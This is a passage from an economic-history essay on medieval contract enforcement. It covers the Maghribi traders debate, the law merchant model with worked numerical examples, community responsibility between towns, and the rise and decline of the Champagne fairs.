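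The sale of Yeshua ben Ismail's pepper is the hardest episode to interpret. Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold it for him at a low price because he was afraid of arousing suspicion, and later sold his own pepper for more. He had no legal duty to share the gain with Yeshua, but he did. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with everyone else, since he was planning to have less to do with Yeshua. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted a smooth end to an unsatisfactory partnership, and they point out that the two men later went to court. Greif replies that the court case came twelve years later and concerned their accounts. Either motive would have led Khalluf to share the money, so we can't tell from this episode which one he had.

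In the first version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie also pointed to Khalluf's remark that he would never have gone into partnership with Yeshua if he had listened to what people said. Greif had read this as regret at ignoring a warning. Even on that reading, Khalluf heard bad reports about Yeshua and dealt with him anyway.

### Slow and unreliable news

Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that news travelled quickly enough to support a boycott across the whole Mediterranean. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Edwards and Ogilvie also disagree with Greif over whether letters condemning a Tunisian trader, Samhun ben Daud, had reached "everyone" or only everyone in his town of Qayrawan. Greif says the word "here", on which the narrower reading depends, appears in only one of three translations.

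Slow news of cheating could greatly raise the wage needed to keep an agent honest. Using the earlier numbers and assuming no chance separations, that wage rises from 10 to about 27 if a cheat can rob two more merchants, one in each of the next two periods, before word reaches them. Greif answers that merchants did not need to hear of every theft, provided they could find out about a man before hiring him. Asking first would solve much of the problem of delay, but it would not protect against a false report.

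False reports worried the traders. Musa ben Hisda, an overseas agent, replied with a heavy heart to an angry letter from his principal, Abu l-Faraj ibn Awkal, protesting that Ibn Awkal had believed other men's unjust words despite knowing Musa's character. Edwards and Ogilvie ask how a community could base collective punishment on information that its members disputed so often. This is hard to answer from the letters, but they show that some merchants gave more weight to a man's record with them than to what others wrote about him.

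### Lawsuits and how to count them

In 2008, Edwards and Ogilvie listed many ways the traders used courts. Traders went to Jewish courts to recover loans, to appoint people who could collect distant debts, and to certify accounts. They also drew up deeds in Muslim courts, and Gil describes the Muslim authorities sending soldiers to make debtors pay. Gil thought that nearly all business associations were based on a deed drawn up by the court. Goitein emphasized friendship and trust in 1967 but formal partnerships in 1973.

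Greif accepts that the traders used courts but questions what they used them for. A court could establish that one man owed another a certain sum, but it had much more trouble establishing what pepper had actually sold for in Palermo or whether an agent had tried hard enough to sell it. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payment, and a contentious case could last for years. Goldberg found no mention of excommunication in the eleventh-century material. Legally, an unpaid friend who handled goods was only a messenger with limited liability. Traders could have gained more legal protection by paying their agents, but most chose not to, which is one of the better arguments for Greif's view.

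In all the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, he finds at most four lawsuits between Maghribi traders over an overseas agent's conduct, none of them in a Muslim court. One of the four, from 1085, appears thirteen times in their footnotes under nine different descriptions, and he complains that they never tell the reader it is the same case.

Greif's broadest count covers 745 documents that Gil published. He classes 29 as court documents but finds only 26 in Gil's larger set, so the categories must be somewhat loose. Of the 29, 12 concern trade. Three of these reflect a dispute over agency and another three are deeds that might, so at most six of the 745 documents, or 0.8 percent, reflect such a dispute. That percentage compares lawsuits with papers of every kind, most of them ordinary business letters, so it doesn't measure how often a cheated merchant went to court.

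Comparing different kinds of legal dispute is more useful. When an agent died abroad, the law required a court to settle the estate. Greif counted 13 such cases and at most six agency disputes, even though each trader took part in many agency relations during his life and left only one estate. Greif also looked at 105 partnership documents published by the Geniza scholar Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and at most three of those reflect a trade dispute. Of the other 70, which concern local commerce and industry, 22 reflect a dispute.

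Edwards and Ogilvie's general objection that legal papers were less likely to survive does not easily explain that difference, because the same storeroom preserved both groups. The objection would still apply if merchants took their long-distance cases to Muslim courts or to courts in other cities more often than their local ones. Greif partly answers this point by noting that the storeroom's Arabic-script papers show traders using Muslim courts for estates and other business, but not for quarrels with their overseas agents.

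Counting words in the letters settles even less. About 5 percent of merchants' letters mention a dispute, according to a figure from Goldberg that both sides use. Two words connected with reputation, one for honour and one for a man's standing and connections, also appear in about 5 percent of the documents. Greif rightly objects that a trader could worry about his reputation without using either word, but a trader could also rely on the law without mentioning a lawsuit.

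### Where the threat failed

The few surviving lawsuits are also the best evidence of cheating that the fear of a boycott failed to prevent. In the 1085 case, Yahuda ben Musa of Alexandria had formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj ten years earlier, and since then Abraham had sent him neither accounts nor money. Yahuda sued only after hearing that Abraham was in Fustat. Greif cites the long wait as evidence that courts had little reach. But the wait counts equally against the effectiveness of the boycott, which had not made Abraham pay either. Abraham had made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants, who were outside the group.

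Abraham ben Saadya, another trader, sent his brother and his son to Fustat with goods. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran off leaving a large debt. The authorities suspected the brother of helping him, confiscated the goods and tried to arrest the brother. He escaped, but they caught Abraham's son and another relative, who both died after being tortured. The brother eventually recovered the goods with a bribe, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court for help getting them back. Losing future trade is a weak threat to someone who expects to make his living from alchemy. The case also suggests why traders might have hesitated to involve the government in their quarrels.

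Greif points out that the accused in these four cases expected an unusually large gain. This fits his theory, in which honesty depends on a wage high enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat, but four cases are only weak confirmation.

### How closed the group was

A boycott is weaker if a cheat can find work outside the group, so the two sides also argue about how much the traders dealt with outsiders. Greif originally found two Muslims among the 97 traders in the letters of Nahray ben Nissim, the leading Maghribi trader in Fustat in the mid-eleventh century. Edwards and Ogilvie reply with examples from elsewhere, including a partnership in Sicilian oil between a Maghribi trader and several Muslims and Jews. They also quote the historian Norman Stillman's description of the "whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents" that served Ibn Awkal's flax business.

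Greif counted six Muslim agents and partners in these examples, or ten at most. That is between 1.1 and 1.8 percent of the 550 or more associates in the same letters. The calculation is biased in his favour because Edwards and Ogilvie were giving examples, not trying to find every Muslim, so the true share could be higher. It would have to be far higher to match Genoa, where non-Genoese handled at least 18.3 percent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The Genoese figure is a share of value rather than of people, but the gap is wide enough that Greif's conclusion probably holds.

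Edwards and Ogilvie also disagree with Greif about what the use of outside agents would show. They argue that if merchants could trust outsiders, some other means of enforcement must have existed. Greif says that an outsider is more expensive because he does not expect work from other members and so has less to lose by cheating. A merchant would therefore use one only when the extra profit covered the extra cost. This is sensible, though it loosens the 1989 definition, in which members agreed to hire only members.

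Greif attributed the contrast with Genoa to culture. He argued that Muslim and Jewish ideas of collective responsibility led Maghribi traders to expect collective punishment, while the more individualistic Genoese came to rely on courts and on each merchant's own dealings. As evidence that Genoese merchants kept their dealings private, he cites thousands of business letters in a sixteenth-century family archive, none of which gives outsiders the details of a deal. Edwards and Ogilvie reject the contrast and say that both groups combined courts with reputation. Even if the two groups behaved differently, they also differed in their courts, governments and family businesses, so a comparison of two cases cannot show that culture was the cause.

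The two sides disagree less about enforcement than their tone suggests. In their published article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements informally. Greif accepts that courts registered contracts, dealt with debts and made misconduct public. Ackerman-Lieberman, whom both sides cite, thinks Greif is undoubtedly correct that reputation helped to preserve a trader's future opportunities.

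Goldberg's 2012 book *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* also describes Geniza traders using both gossip and legal mechanisms to manage distant agents. There is reasonably good evidence, the best of it in Abun's letters, that a trader with a bad reputation could lose business with people he had never harmed. The evidence that every member of a defined group refused to deal with a cheat is much weaker, since none of the episodes shows all of them doing so.

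### Who decided what counted as cheating

Greif's model assumes that everyone can recognise a cheat. In the letters, the merchant who had lost money was usually the first to call something cheating, and his correspondents then had to decide whether to believe him. He could strengthen his case by going to court, as Yaqub did, even if the court could not make the other man pay. Greif agrees that courts helped define misconduct as well as publicise it. Traders often sat as lay judges, and Goitein thought that in business matters the Jewish court was largely a merchants' court.

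Respected elders sometimes settled disputes without a formal judgment. When Khalluf and Yeshua finally fell out over their accounts, elders went through the figures and proposed a complicated settlement, which was then recorded in a deed. Careful agents prepared for such inquiries by selling in front of witnesses, whom they named in their letters.

Some offences seem to have come from the customs of trade. Hayyim ben Emmanuel, in al-Mahdiyya, had to deny a rumour that he was trespassing on other merchants' territory, which Gil says people regarded as a grave offence. Ackerman-Lieberman found that Jewish law also affected the traders' norms of good conduct. *Historical Agency*, a review in the Jewish Review of Books, describes research by the historian Mark Cohen on how merchants' customs influenced the law code of Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish scholar.

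It was often hard to tell whether an agent had done wrong. Goitein named agents who acted against instructions and caused losses as one of the main sources of discord in the letters. An agent who ignored an order to sell at once might have been careless, or he might have known that a rival cargo was due to leave the following week. Most letters to agents do not state how much discretion the agents had. According to Greif, merchants in such cases did not sue and generally did not threaten to.

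## A court that keeps records but cannot compel: the law merchant model

A Maghribi trader could ask friends about a man they knew, but a merchant in a crowded market of strangers may have nobody to ask. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used a mathematical model to show how a judge who could not seize goods or jail anyone might still keep such strangers honest. Historians dispute whether such judges ever existed.

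Suppose two merchants agree on an exchange and each then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep his promise. If both are honest, each earns 30. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater earns 90 and the partner loses 60. If both cheat, each earns nothing, as if they had not traded. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer honest trade to none. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

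### Why strangers cheat

Two merchants who meet every month can punish each other's cheating. Milgrom and his co-authors show that merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice can also stay honest, provided everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Under their rule, if a merchant cheats, the next honest merchant he meets cheats him in return. He has to accept this, and everyone then treats him as honest again. A merchant who fails to punish a cheater is punished the same way. With the numbers above, a cheater gains an extra 60. In the next round he loses 60 instead of earning 30, a difference of 90, which is worth 81 today if δ is 0.9, more than the 60 he gained.

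The authors then remove traders' information about their partners. They borrow a setup from the economist Robert Townsend, in which two endless lines of traders move past each other in opposite directions. No pair ever meets twice, and nothing a trader does can affect how his later partners treat him, even indirectly, so everyone cheats at every meeting. The economist Michihiro Kandori had found that honest trade could survive without this information under other patterns of meeting, but even a minor disturbance made it break down.

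### One round with a judge

The law merchant model adds a judge who keeps records. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge 10 to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment against him. Both partners know who has asked. After the trade, a merchant who was honest but was cheated can complain at a cost of 20, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.

In the basic model, the judge is honest and never makes a mistake. If the complaint is true, he awards damages of, for example, 40. Suppose half of what the loser gives up is wasted in selling his assets and moving the money, so that the award costs him 80. The loser can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment permanently and reports it to anyone who asks.

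In the proposed strategy, merchants with clean records ask the court about each other and trade honestly if both have asked and both are clean. Otherwise they don't trade. A merchant who is cheated complains to the court, and whoever loses the case pays the judgment. This strategy is an equilibrium if no merchant can gain by departing from it while the others follow it, so merchants need a separate reason to follow each step.

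Merchants who lose in court pay to protect their future trade. A merchant with a clean record earns 30 a round and pays the fee of 10, which leaves him 20. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that income, starting next round, is worth 180 today. Nobody will trade with him again if he refuses to pay the judgment, so he pays 80 to keep future income worth 180.

A trader who cheats but pays the judgment against him keeps a clean record, because the record lists unpaid judgments rather than past cheating. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out this way of clearing one's name, which is easy to overlook because nobody cheats in equilibrium. In Greif's account, the Maghribi traders also took a cheat back once he had compensated his victim.

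Victims complain for the money. The 60 is gone, but a complaint that costs 20 brings in 40. A victim's complaint also creates a record that benefits other merchants, but he doesn't need to care about warning them.

Merchants pay for the enquiry because a merchant who hasn't asked about his partner can't complain if he is cheated. Without this rule he would have little reason to pay, since every record is clean in equilibrium and no later partner will know whether he asked. With it, a partner can safely cheat a merchant who hasn't asked, so the merchant pays 10 to protect a profit of 30. His enquiry also benefits everyone else by checking his partner's record.

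Merchants protect themselves by refusing to deal with a debtor. Nobody will trade with him in future whatever he does now, so he has no reason to be honest, and anyone who trusted him would lose 60. Hadfield and Weingast note that in a version of this model, as in Greif's, the punisher loses nothing by punishing. The judge also removes the need to punish people who fail to punish.

Honesty is again only one of the stable outcomes. If everyone expects everyone else to cheat and ignore awards, nobody has a reason to pay for enquiries.

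### How large the award must be

Milgrom and colleagues measure everything in units of the profit from one honest trade. In those units, α is what a merchant gets by cheating an honest partner, Q is the cost of an enquiry and C is the cost of a complaint. J is the award, and f(J) is what paying it costs the loser, which is never less than J itself. The equilibrium exists if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

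The left side is the value of all future honest trade, net of the judge's fees. Paying the award must cost the loser no more than that, or the loser will refuse. It must also cost at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or merchants will cheat and then pay the award. The term f(C) ensures that the award at least covers the victim's cost of complaining.

In the example, the loser's cost has to lie between 60 and 180, so any award from 30 to 90 will work. An award of 100 would cost the loser 200, and he would leave the market rather than pay. His victim would foresee this and not complain, so the cheat would go unpunished.

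The condition does not include the victim's loss. The award has to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but it need not fully compensate the victim. In this example, he loses 60 and recovers a net 20.

The system can also fail if too much of a payment is lost in transfer. If nine tenths were lost, the loser would have to pay 200 to deliver an award of 20, which is just enough to cover the cost of a complaint. Milgrom, North and Weingast expect this problem where traders live far apart and hold their wealth in land or family connections, which are hard to turn into cash.

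Merchants must also value future trade enough. If δ falls below 0.75 in the example, future trade is worth less than 60 and no award can work. Merchants in the model live forever and trade in every round, but a real merchant on his last journey would have no future profits to protect, so the judge could do nothing to him.

Milgrom and colleagues show that the conditions can hold even in quite bad circumstances. In their most extreme example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, enquiries use up a third of honest profits, a complaint costs three times the profit on a trade, and half of any payment is lost. At δ = 0.9, the system only just works. The gain from cheating, the loser's cost and the value of future trade all equal six times the profit on an honest trade, so it would fail if conditions got any worse.

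### How little the judge has to tell

Without a judge, merchants would need a great deal of information about one another. A man who cheated last month may have been punishing the person he cheated, so a merchant would also have to know what that person had done before. Finding out could mean tracing and questioning a partner's previous partners.

The judge replaces all of this with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose 1,000 merchants make 500 trades in a round. Reporting each trade to the 998 merchants outside it would take 499,000 reports, whereas the judge has to answer only 1,000 questions. Almendares contrasts this with blockchain ledgers such as Bitcoin's, which record every past transaction, far more than the model needs to keep traders honest.

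Most of the system's costs are never incurred, because nobody cheats in equilibrium and so nobody pays to complain or loses money in transferring awards. Those costs matter only because the threat to complain has to be believable. The merchants' one regular expense is the enquiry fee. Milgrom and colleagues concede that they cannot prove this is the cheapest possible arrangement, and that a judge who gave less complete information might deter cheating at lower cost when the temptation to cheat is small.

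The court's answer is useful only if it refers to the right person. Medieval merchants in the model cannot change their names, but online traders can often open new accounts. If the debtor in the example could buy a new identity for 50, he would never pay more than 50 to keep his old one clean, which is too little to deter cheating. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) adds cheap identities to the 1990 model and simulates a market for data. In the simulation, shared records helped only if someone first verified who the sellers were. The simulation is not calibrated to real markets, and one of the paper's authors works for the alliance that promotes the certification body the paper favours, but the arithmetic in the example supports the same conclusion.

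Mano and colleagues also allow for fraud that buyers discover only some of the time. In the merchants' example, if a victim could detect and prove cheating only half the time, the award would have to cost the loser at least 120 to deter cheating. If he could do so less than a third of the time, the award would have to cost more than 180, and losers would refuse to pay.

A merchant's record also has to reach the other markets where he trades. The 1990 model has a single judge, and the paper acknowledges as a weakness that it does not explain how news of cheating in one trading centre would reach the next. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to a large one with his standing intact. The paper suggests that this gave large fairs an advantage over small ones.

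### A judge who takes bribes

A judge whose word can end a merchant's career could easily abuse that power. Milgrom and colleagues consider in detail an abuse in which the judge demands a bribe from a merchant with a clean record. The judge makes the demand before traders make their enquiries, and threatens to report the merchant as a debtor if the bribe isn't paid. The merchant has no way to tell others what happened.

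Their answer depends on what merchants expect to follow. Everyone believes that a man who pays once will face new demands in every later round, large enough to take all his profit. Once he has paid, he therefore has no future income to protect. The best he can do is cheat his current partner, ignore the award and leave with at most 80, which is the 90 from cheating less the enquiry fee. If he refuses the bribe, he sits out one round and keeps future trade worth 180. He refuses, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the demand. In general this works if

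α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ),

in addition to the earlier condition.

This defence is fairly fragile. A refusal costs the judge only his fee on one contract, so if even a few frightened merchants paid large bribes, he would profit by threatening everyone. The proof shows that honest judging is possible when merchants hold the right beliefs, but it does not explain why they would.

Milgrom and colleagues did not solve the kind of corruption they thought was probably the hardest to prevent. A debtor can bribe the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. He then cheats someone new, again refuses to pay, and shares the proceeds with the judge. The new victim doesn't know about the bribe until it is too late.

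A judge who lives on fees may also become lenient without taking bribes. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, modelled an online marketplace that labels sellers good or bad and takes a commission on each sale. It earns more if it labels some bad sellers good, because buyers then buy from them too. If it does this too often, honest sellers leave and trade stops. In one of their examples, a platform that correctly labels 90 percent of good sellers could also label up to about 42 percent of bad ones good before trade collapsed. The desire to stay in business therefore limits dishonesty but does not eliminate it. They also found that a platform free to set its own commission may earn most by paying for accurate ratings.

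### When communities give way to courts

Milgrom and colleagues thought that states eventually replaced private judges because state enforcement cost less. If a court can seize a debtor's goods, merchants don't each have to pay for an enquiry before every trade, and the saving grows with the volume of trade. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, argue that the kind of trade mattered more than the amount.

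In one model, traders are located around a circle. The distance between two traders can represent geography or differences in knowledge, skills or family ties. Traders who are close together meet more often and are more likely to hear about each other's behavior. After each trade, both sides report what happened, and a cheat's next partner refuses to deal with him if the news has arrived. There is no central record. The courts can force a loser to pay, but they understand the trade less well than its members do, and victims with good claims sometimes lose.

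A numerical example, with its figures multiplied by 100, shows why courts suit large deals. An honest trade between close neighbours brings each side 100, and a cheated trader loses 50, so a court awards 150 to put him where honest dealing would have left him. He wins 45 percent of the time, so he can expect 67.50 on average from a lawsuit, but suing costs 100, so he won't sue. If trade with a distant partner is worth twice as much, the average award is 135 and suing makes sense.

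Gossip, unlike a court, works best between nearby traders. When distant trade is more valuable than local trade, the temptation to cheat grows with distance, while news of the cheating becomes less likely to reach the cheat's next partner. Communities then keep nearby traders honest and courts protect valuable trade between distant ones, but there may be trade at intermediate distances that neither can support.

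Courts and community punishment also affect each other. When a deal is so valuable that the likely damages alone would not deter cheating, the added risk of losing future partners may be enough. But courts weaken the community's punishment. A merchant may still trade with a known cheat if a court would make him keep his side of the deal, so the cheat loses fewer deals and has less to fear from gossip.

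Masten and Prüfer use this to explain why community enforcement in Europe first spread and then declined. Shipbuilders adopted stronger designs from about 1180. The largest cargo ships carried less than 75 tons in the early Middle Ages, but by 1600 some in the Mediterranean carried more than 1,000. Cheaper transport at first brought modest long-distance trade among merchants who knew one another. Later it brought many more goods, ports and unfamiliar partners, and courts were better suited to this kind of trade.

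Masten and Prüfer make a good case that the growing strength of states doesn't by itself explain why courts took over. In the late twelfth century, English royal courts handled property and crime but declined to enforce private agreements. China and India had large, unified empires for long periods, yet merchants there continued to rely on families and associations. Masten and Prüfer attribute this partly to costly overland transport and smaller ships. Typical Chinese vessels carried between 20 and 200 tons at the end of the sixteenth century. They offer this as a possible addition to the explanations of other scholars, who point to religion and kinship. A comparison of a few regions can't separate these causes.

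### Agreement on what cheating is

In the 1990 model by Milgrom and colleagues, each merchant either deals honestly or cheats, and both partners know what the other did. A false complaint is therefore a lie, and the judge never mistakes it for a true one. He has to find out what happened, but he never has to decide whether a late delivery or thin packing counts as cheating. Almendares suggests that a central judge is useful where people disagree about what counts as cheating, but the model doesn't include such disagreement.

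The system would break down if merchants who mean to be honest often misjudged what the judge will call cheating. Suppose the award is again 40, which costs the loser 80, and each merchant loses a case in one trade out of four and wins one equally often. Losing costs him an average of 20 a round and winning brings in 5, so his profit falls from 20 a round to 5. His future trade is now worth only 45, and he will not pay 80 to protect it. No other award would work either, because any award small enough for him to pay would be too small to deter deliberate cheating.

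## What the records show about the Champagne fairs and the law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast offered the Champagne fairs as the main historical example of their private judge, who could record a bad debt but not collect it. The judges at the fairs, however, were officials of the ruler and could seize a debtor's goods or jail him.

Six fairs a year rotated among the four towns of Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube. Each lasted about six weeks, with a break afterwards for the merchants to move on, so there was a market for most of the year. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, describe the fairs' core business as the exchange of Flemish and French cloth and wool for spices and luxuries from Italian and Provençal merchants. Merchants often sold cloth on short-term credit, so a buyer could take his goods home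 before paying for them.

### One unpaid debt

Suppose that around 1270 a merchant from Lucca, in Tuscany, bought cloth on credit from a merchant of Ypres, in Flanders. They could take their contract to the fair wardens, whom the count of Champagne appointed to police the fairs and judge disputes. The wardens would witness the contract and attach the seal of the fairs. Many merchants had a church court seal their contracts instead, and a church court then heard any dispute. Others relied on a notary, a moneychanger or witnesses, and the wardens would hear complaints about those debts too.

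If the buyer failed to pay while he was still in Champagne, the wardens could deal with him directly. According to a late thirteenth-century list of the fairs' privileges and customs, their court sat three times a day and allowed adjournments of only one day. Once a creditor produced an unpaid bond, officials could arrest the debtor and sell his goods to cover the debt. Hearings were probably slower in practice, since a reform plan that the wardens and French merchants drew up around 1315–22 began by asking for quicker ones.

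If the buyer has gone home, the wardens cannot reach him. For a fee, they write to ask the authorities in Lucca to seize his goods or send him back. If Lucca does nothing, the wardens write again. After at least three letters, they can threaten a fair ban, which would exclude Lucca's merchants from future fairs and make their goods and persons liable for the debt. Lucca can still send someone to explain why it has not made him pay, or appeal to a higher court.

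### Whose judges they were

Edwards and Ogilvie show that the wardens were public officials, not private judges as the 1990 paper claimed. The counts appointed them from the 1170s at the latest, and the kings of France did so after 1285, when Champagne came under the French crown. Anyone who lost before the wardens could appeal to the counts' high court, the Jours de Troyes, and after 1285 to the Parlement of Paris, the royal court of appeal. In 1306 a Genoese merchant took his case to Paris because the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian.

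Merchants could also choose among other public courts. The count's provosts judged cases from a wooden lodge at each fair, and in 1252 the count allowed the mayor of Provins a lodge beside theirs. For the first week of the autumn fair in Provins, the priory of St Ayoul took over all jurisdiction. Its court was so busy that it usually sat until midnight on the last day of that week. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to judge impartially. It may also have encouraged them to favour creditors, since the person suing usually chose the court.

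Evidence beyond the rulers' charters also suggests that merchants used these courts. In 1278 a Florentine declared before the mayor's court in Provins that he and his associates had been paid a debt from the fairs, and the town's accounts include the cost of carrying benches into the mayor's lodge.

There is much less evidence for the fairs' early decades. The fairs dominated European trade from about 1180, but the first known contract witnessed by the wardens dates from 1225, and the evidence that the wardens could confiscate goods, fine and imprison comes from the 1260s. There is also no sign that they used a fair ban to collect a commercial debt before 1260.

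Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors usually paid in those years because a man who fled would have to avoid the fairs for good or face the courts when he returned. As in the 1990 model, he would pay as long as his future trade was worth more to him than the debt. In Champagne, though, a debtor who fled stayed away for fear of arrest, so other merchants did not have to refuse to deal with him.

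### Holding a whole town liable

In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, a draft from his 2006 book on institutions, Greif argued that the fairs depended on pressure between towns. Under what he called the community responsibility system, a town was responsible for the debts of each of its merchants.

Suppose the merchant from Lucca owes 100 in Ypres and goes home without paying. His creditor complains to the Ypres court. If the court believes him, it seizes the goods of every Lucca merchant in town and demands 110 from Lucca to cover the debt, the creditor's costs of 5 and the Ypres court's costs of 5. Lucca's court then investigates, which costs another 5. If it agrees that the debt is real, it fines the debtor 115 and sends 110 to Ypres, which returns the goods.

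Greif assumes that each court cares only about its own townspeople. Lucca's court pays because refusing would cost them more. If the seized goods are worth 60 and Lucca's future trade in Ypres is worth 300 today, refusing would lose its people 360 and save them 115. In general, a town pays if

F + G ≥ D + K,

where F is the value of its future trade with the other town, G is the value of the seized goods, D is the debt with interest, and K is the cost of the complaint and both investigations. The Ypres court must also value future trade more than the goods it could keep. Under these conditions, even a biased court has a reason to give foreigners justice.

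The threat works against an old man on his last journey because his town will still want to trade after he is dead. The private judge could not deter such a man. The creditor needs to know only the man's name and town, not his record. Greif argues that merchants could prove where they came from by travelling and lodging with their fellow townsmen and using their scribes.

Two honest courts may still disagree about whether the man has paid. If either city always gave way, the other could cheat, Ypres by inventing debts and Lucca by denying real ones. Greif concludes that a disagreement must lead to a period of seizures and lost trade long enough to make lying unprofitable. Pisa and Florence accepted this in a 1214 treaty that provided for retaliation if their judges could not settle a dispute. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked a Florentine court for retaliation against Pisa over a debt,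 and the court granted it after Pisa refused to pay.

There is good evidence that towns did this. Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties up to 1300, 33 regulate the practice, and Greif found 36 cases of dispute, confiscation or suspended trade involving Florence between 1280 and 1298. He acknowledges that historians have not yet established how important it was compared with other ways of enforcing contracts.

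The English evidence is mixed. In 1275 a royal statute ended the practice of making an English community pay for a member's debts. Sachs (2002), in *The ‘Law Merchant’ and the Fair Court of St. Ives*, found that the court of this large fair obeyed and never again seized an English community's goods in an individual's dispute. Yet Greif counted 139 letters on economic matters in the London mayor's correspondence for 1324–33, and 59 of them mention community responsibility. This is weaker support than it looks, because Greif notes that only a quarter of the letters concern commercial transactions, while the others are about stolen goods and tolls.

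### The dispute over Champagne

Greif wrote that the authorities at the Champagne fairs gave up their legal rights over visiting merchants, each of whom was subject to the law of his own community. The documents Edwards and Ogilvie cite contradict this. In 1245 the count exempted some Italian and Provençal merchants from the wardens' court but placed them under his own direct jurisdiction. Consuls, who represented a city's merchants at the fairs, first appear in 1246. Only Italian and Provençal groups ever had them, so the Flemish, who supplied much of the cloth, had none. A consul could judge only disputes within his own group.

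Edwards and Ogilvie also object that the fair ban was a public legal procedure in which merchant communities played no part. In 1294, for example, the wardens' messenger took a request about a debtor to the merchant guild's consuls in Siena, who sent him to the city's chief magistrate because the magistrate had more power. This objection is weaker. The communities in Greif's theory are self-governing towns with their own courts, so he would expect a city magistrate to make the debtor pay.

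A case from 1299–1300 fits Greif's theory less well. The wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban London's merchants from the fairs. They were pressuring the court that could arrest the debtor, whereas in Greif's system they would have held Florence responsible for his debt.

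The dates are the most serious problem for Greif's argument. If the wardens did not use bans to collect commercial debts until after 1260, collective liability cannot explain why the fairs had already flourished for eighty years.

### How well the fair ban worked

A fair ban combined official force with pressure on people outside the ruler's authority. At the fairs, officials kept banned merchants out, so other traders didn't have to give up profitable deals to punish them. But the wardens had no power in Lucca or London. They had to hope that a city would make one man pay rather than let all its merchants lose access to the fairs.

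Cities often resisted the fair wardens. London delayed them for seven years, from 1293 to 1300, and Florence for four. The Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid fair debt. Venice answered in 1299 that the debtor had left town. The wardens could overreach even within France. In 1277 the Parlement of Paris imprisoned them for demanding that a royal bailiff appear in their court.

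Bans could also fail after the wardens had imposed them. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. In 1297 creditors from Ypres reached an agreement with the Ricciardi, a company from Lucca, that let the company attend although Lucca was under a ban. The head of the Italian merchants' association at the fairs arranged the agreement. It may have been a sensible way to recover some money, but it also showed other debtors that they could negotiate.

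These cases probably make the ban look weaker than it was, because a debtor who paid after the first letter left fewer records than one whose city argued for years. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that creditors would not have kept paying for letters if they had no hope of success, and Milan would be unlikely to have appealed to Paris against a ban in 1296 if the ban were not hurting it.

Banning a town reduced the fairs' customers and the ruler's revenue, and it deprived innocent merchants of their trade. Edwards and Ogilvie think this is why the wardens had to go through so many steps before imposing a ban. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model also lose by punishing. A city that doubted the wardens would impose a ban had little reason to act on their letters.

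The London case also shows how much enforcement depended on agreement about the facts. The mayor had held a hearing and reached the opposite conclusion from the wardens, and no court had authority over both. A ban would therefore have punished Londoners for a disagreement between two courts. The wardens claimed in a letter of 1295 that the customs of the fairs overrode those of all other territories, but London evidently did not accept this.

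### Why the fairs declined

Edwards and Ogilvie attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs to their rulers. The counts protected merchants on the road as well as at the fairs. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation. About a century later, another count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs because people from Piacenza had kidnapped and robbed travellers in Italy. The counts earned a large income from the fairs and did not sell local merchants privileges over foreigners.

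Philip IV of France, who took over in 1285, needed money and was soon at war with Flanders. In 1291 his officials arrested Italian merchants and made them pay for permission to keep trading. On 2 January 1297, at the opening of the Lagny fair, they arrested all the Flemish merchants and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Having lost their goods, some of the Flemish could not pay their debts and were banned from the fairs until they did. In 1303 the king also prohibited exports of wool and unfinished cloth, which Italians had come to buy.

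Tax receipts fell at about this time. The five fairs with good records brought in about 5,800 livres around 1275 and 8,383 in 1296, but only 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310. The crown introduced new taxes between 1292 and 1296, which inflated the 1296 figure. But the same five fairs had yielded at least 4,360 livres before those taxes, so trade had probably shrunk by 1299.

The historian Robert-Henri Bautier dated the decline of the fairs' trade in goods to about 1260 and blamed changes in the value of gold and silver and the growth of Italian cloth-making. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the relevant changes in both came after 1315, when the fairs were already in serious trouble. Bautier also played down the war because, by his count, Flemish cloth made up only 20 percent of one Sienese company's purchases at the fairs in 1294. He left out three towns that were still Flemish at the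 time, and including them raises the share to 40 percent. One company is a small sample, but the correction removes his main reason for thinking that the loss of the Flemish hardly mattered.

The case that royal policy damaged the fairs is therefore strong. It is harder to show that the courts made the fairs successful, since the counts also protected travellers, built canals and road defences, and treated foreigners equally. The decline also shows a risk of relying on a ruler for enforcement. Officials with the power to seize debtors' goods can use it against honest merchants, and no one at Lagny in 1297 could stop them from doing so.

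### The idea of a merchants' law

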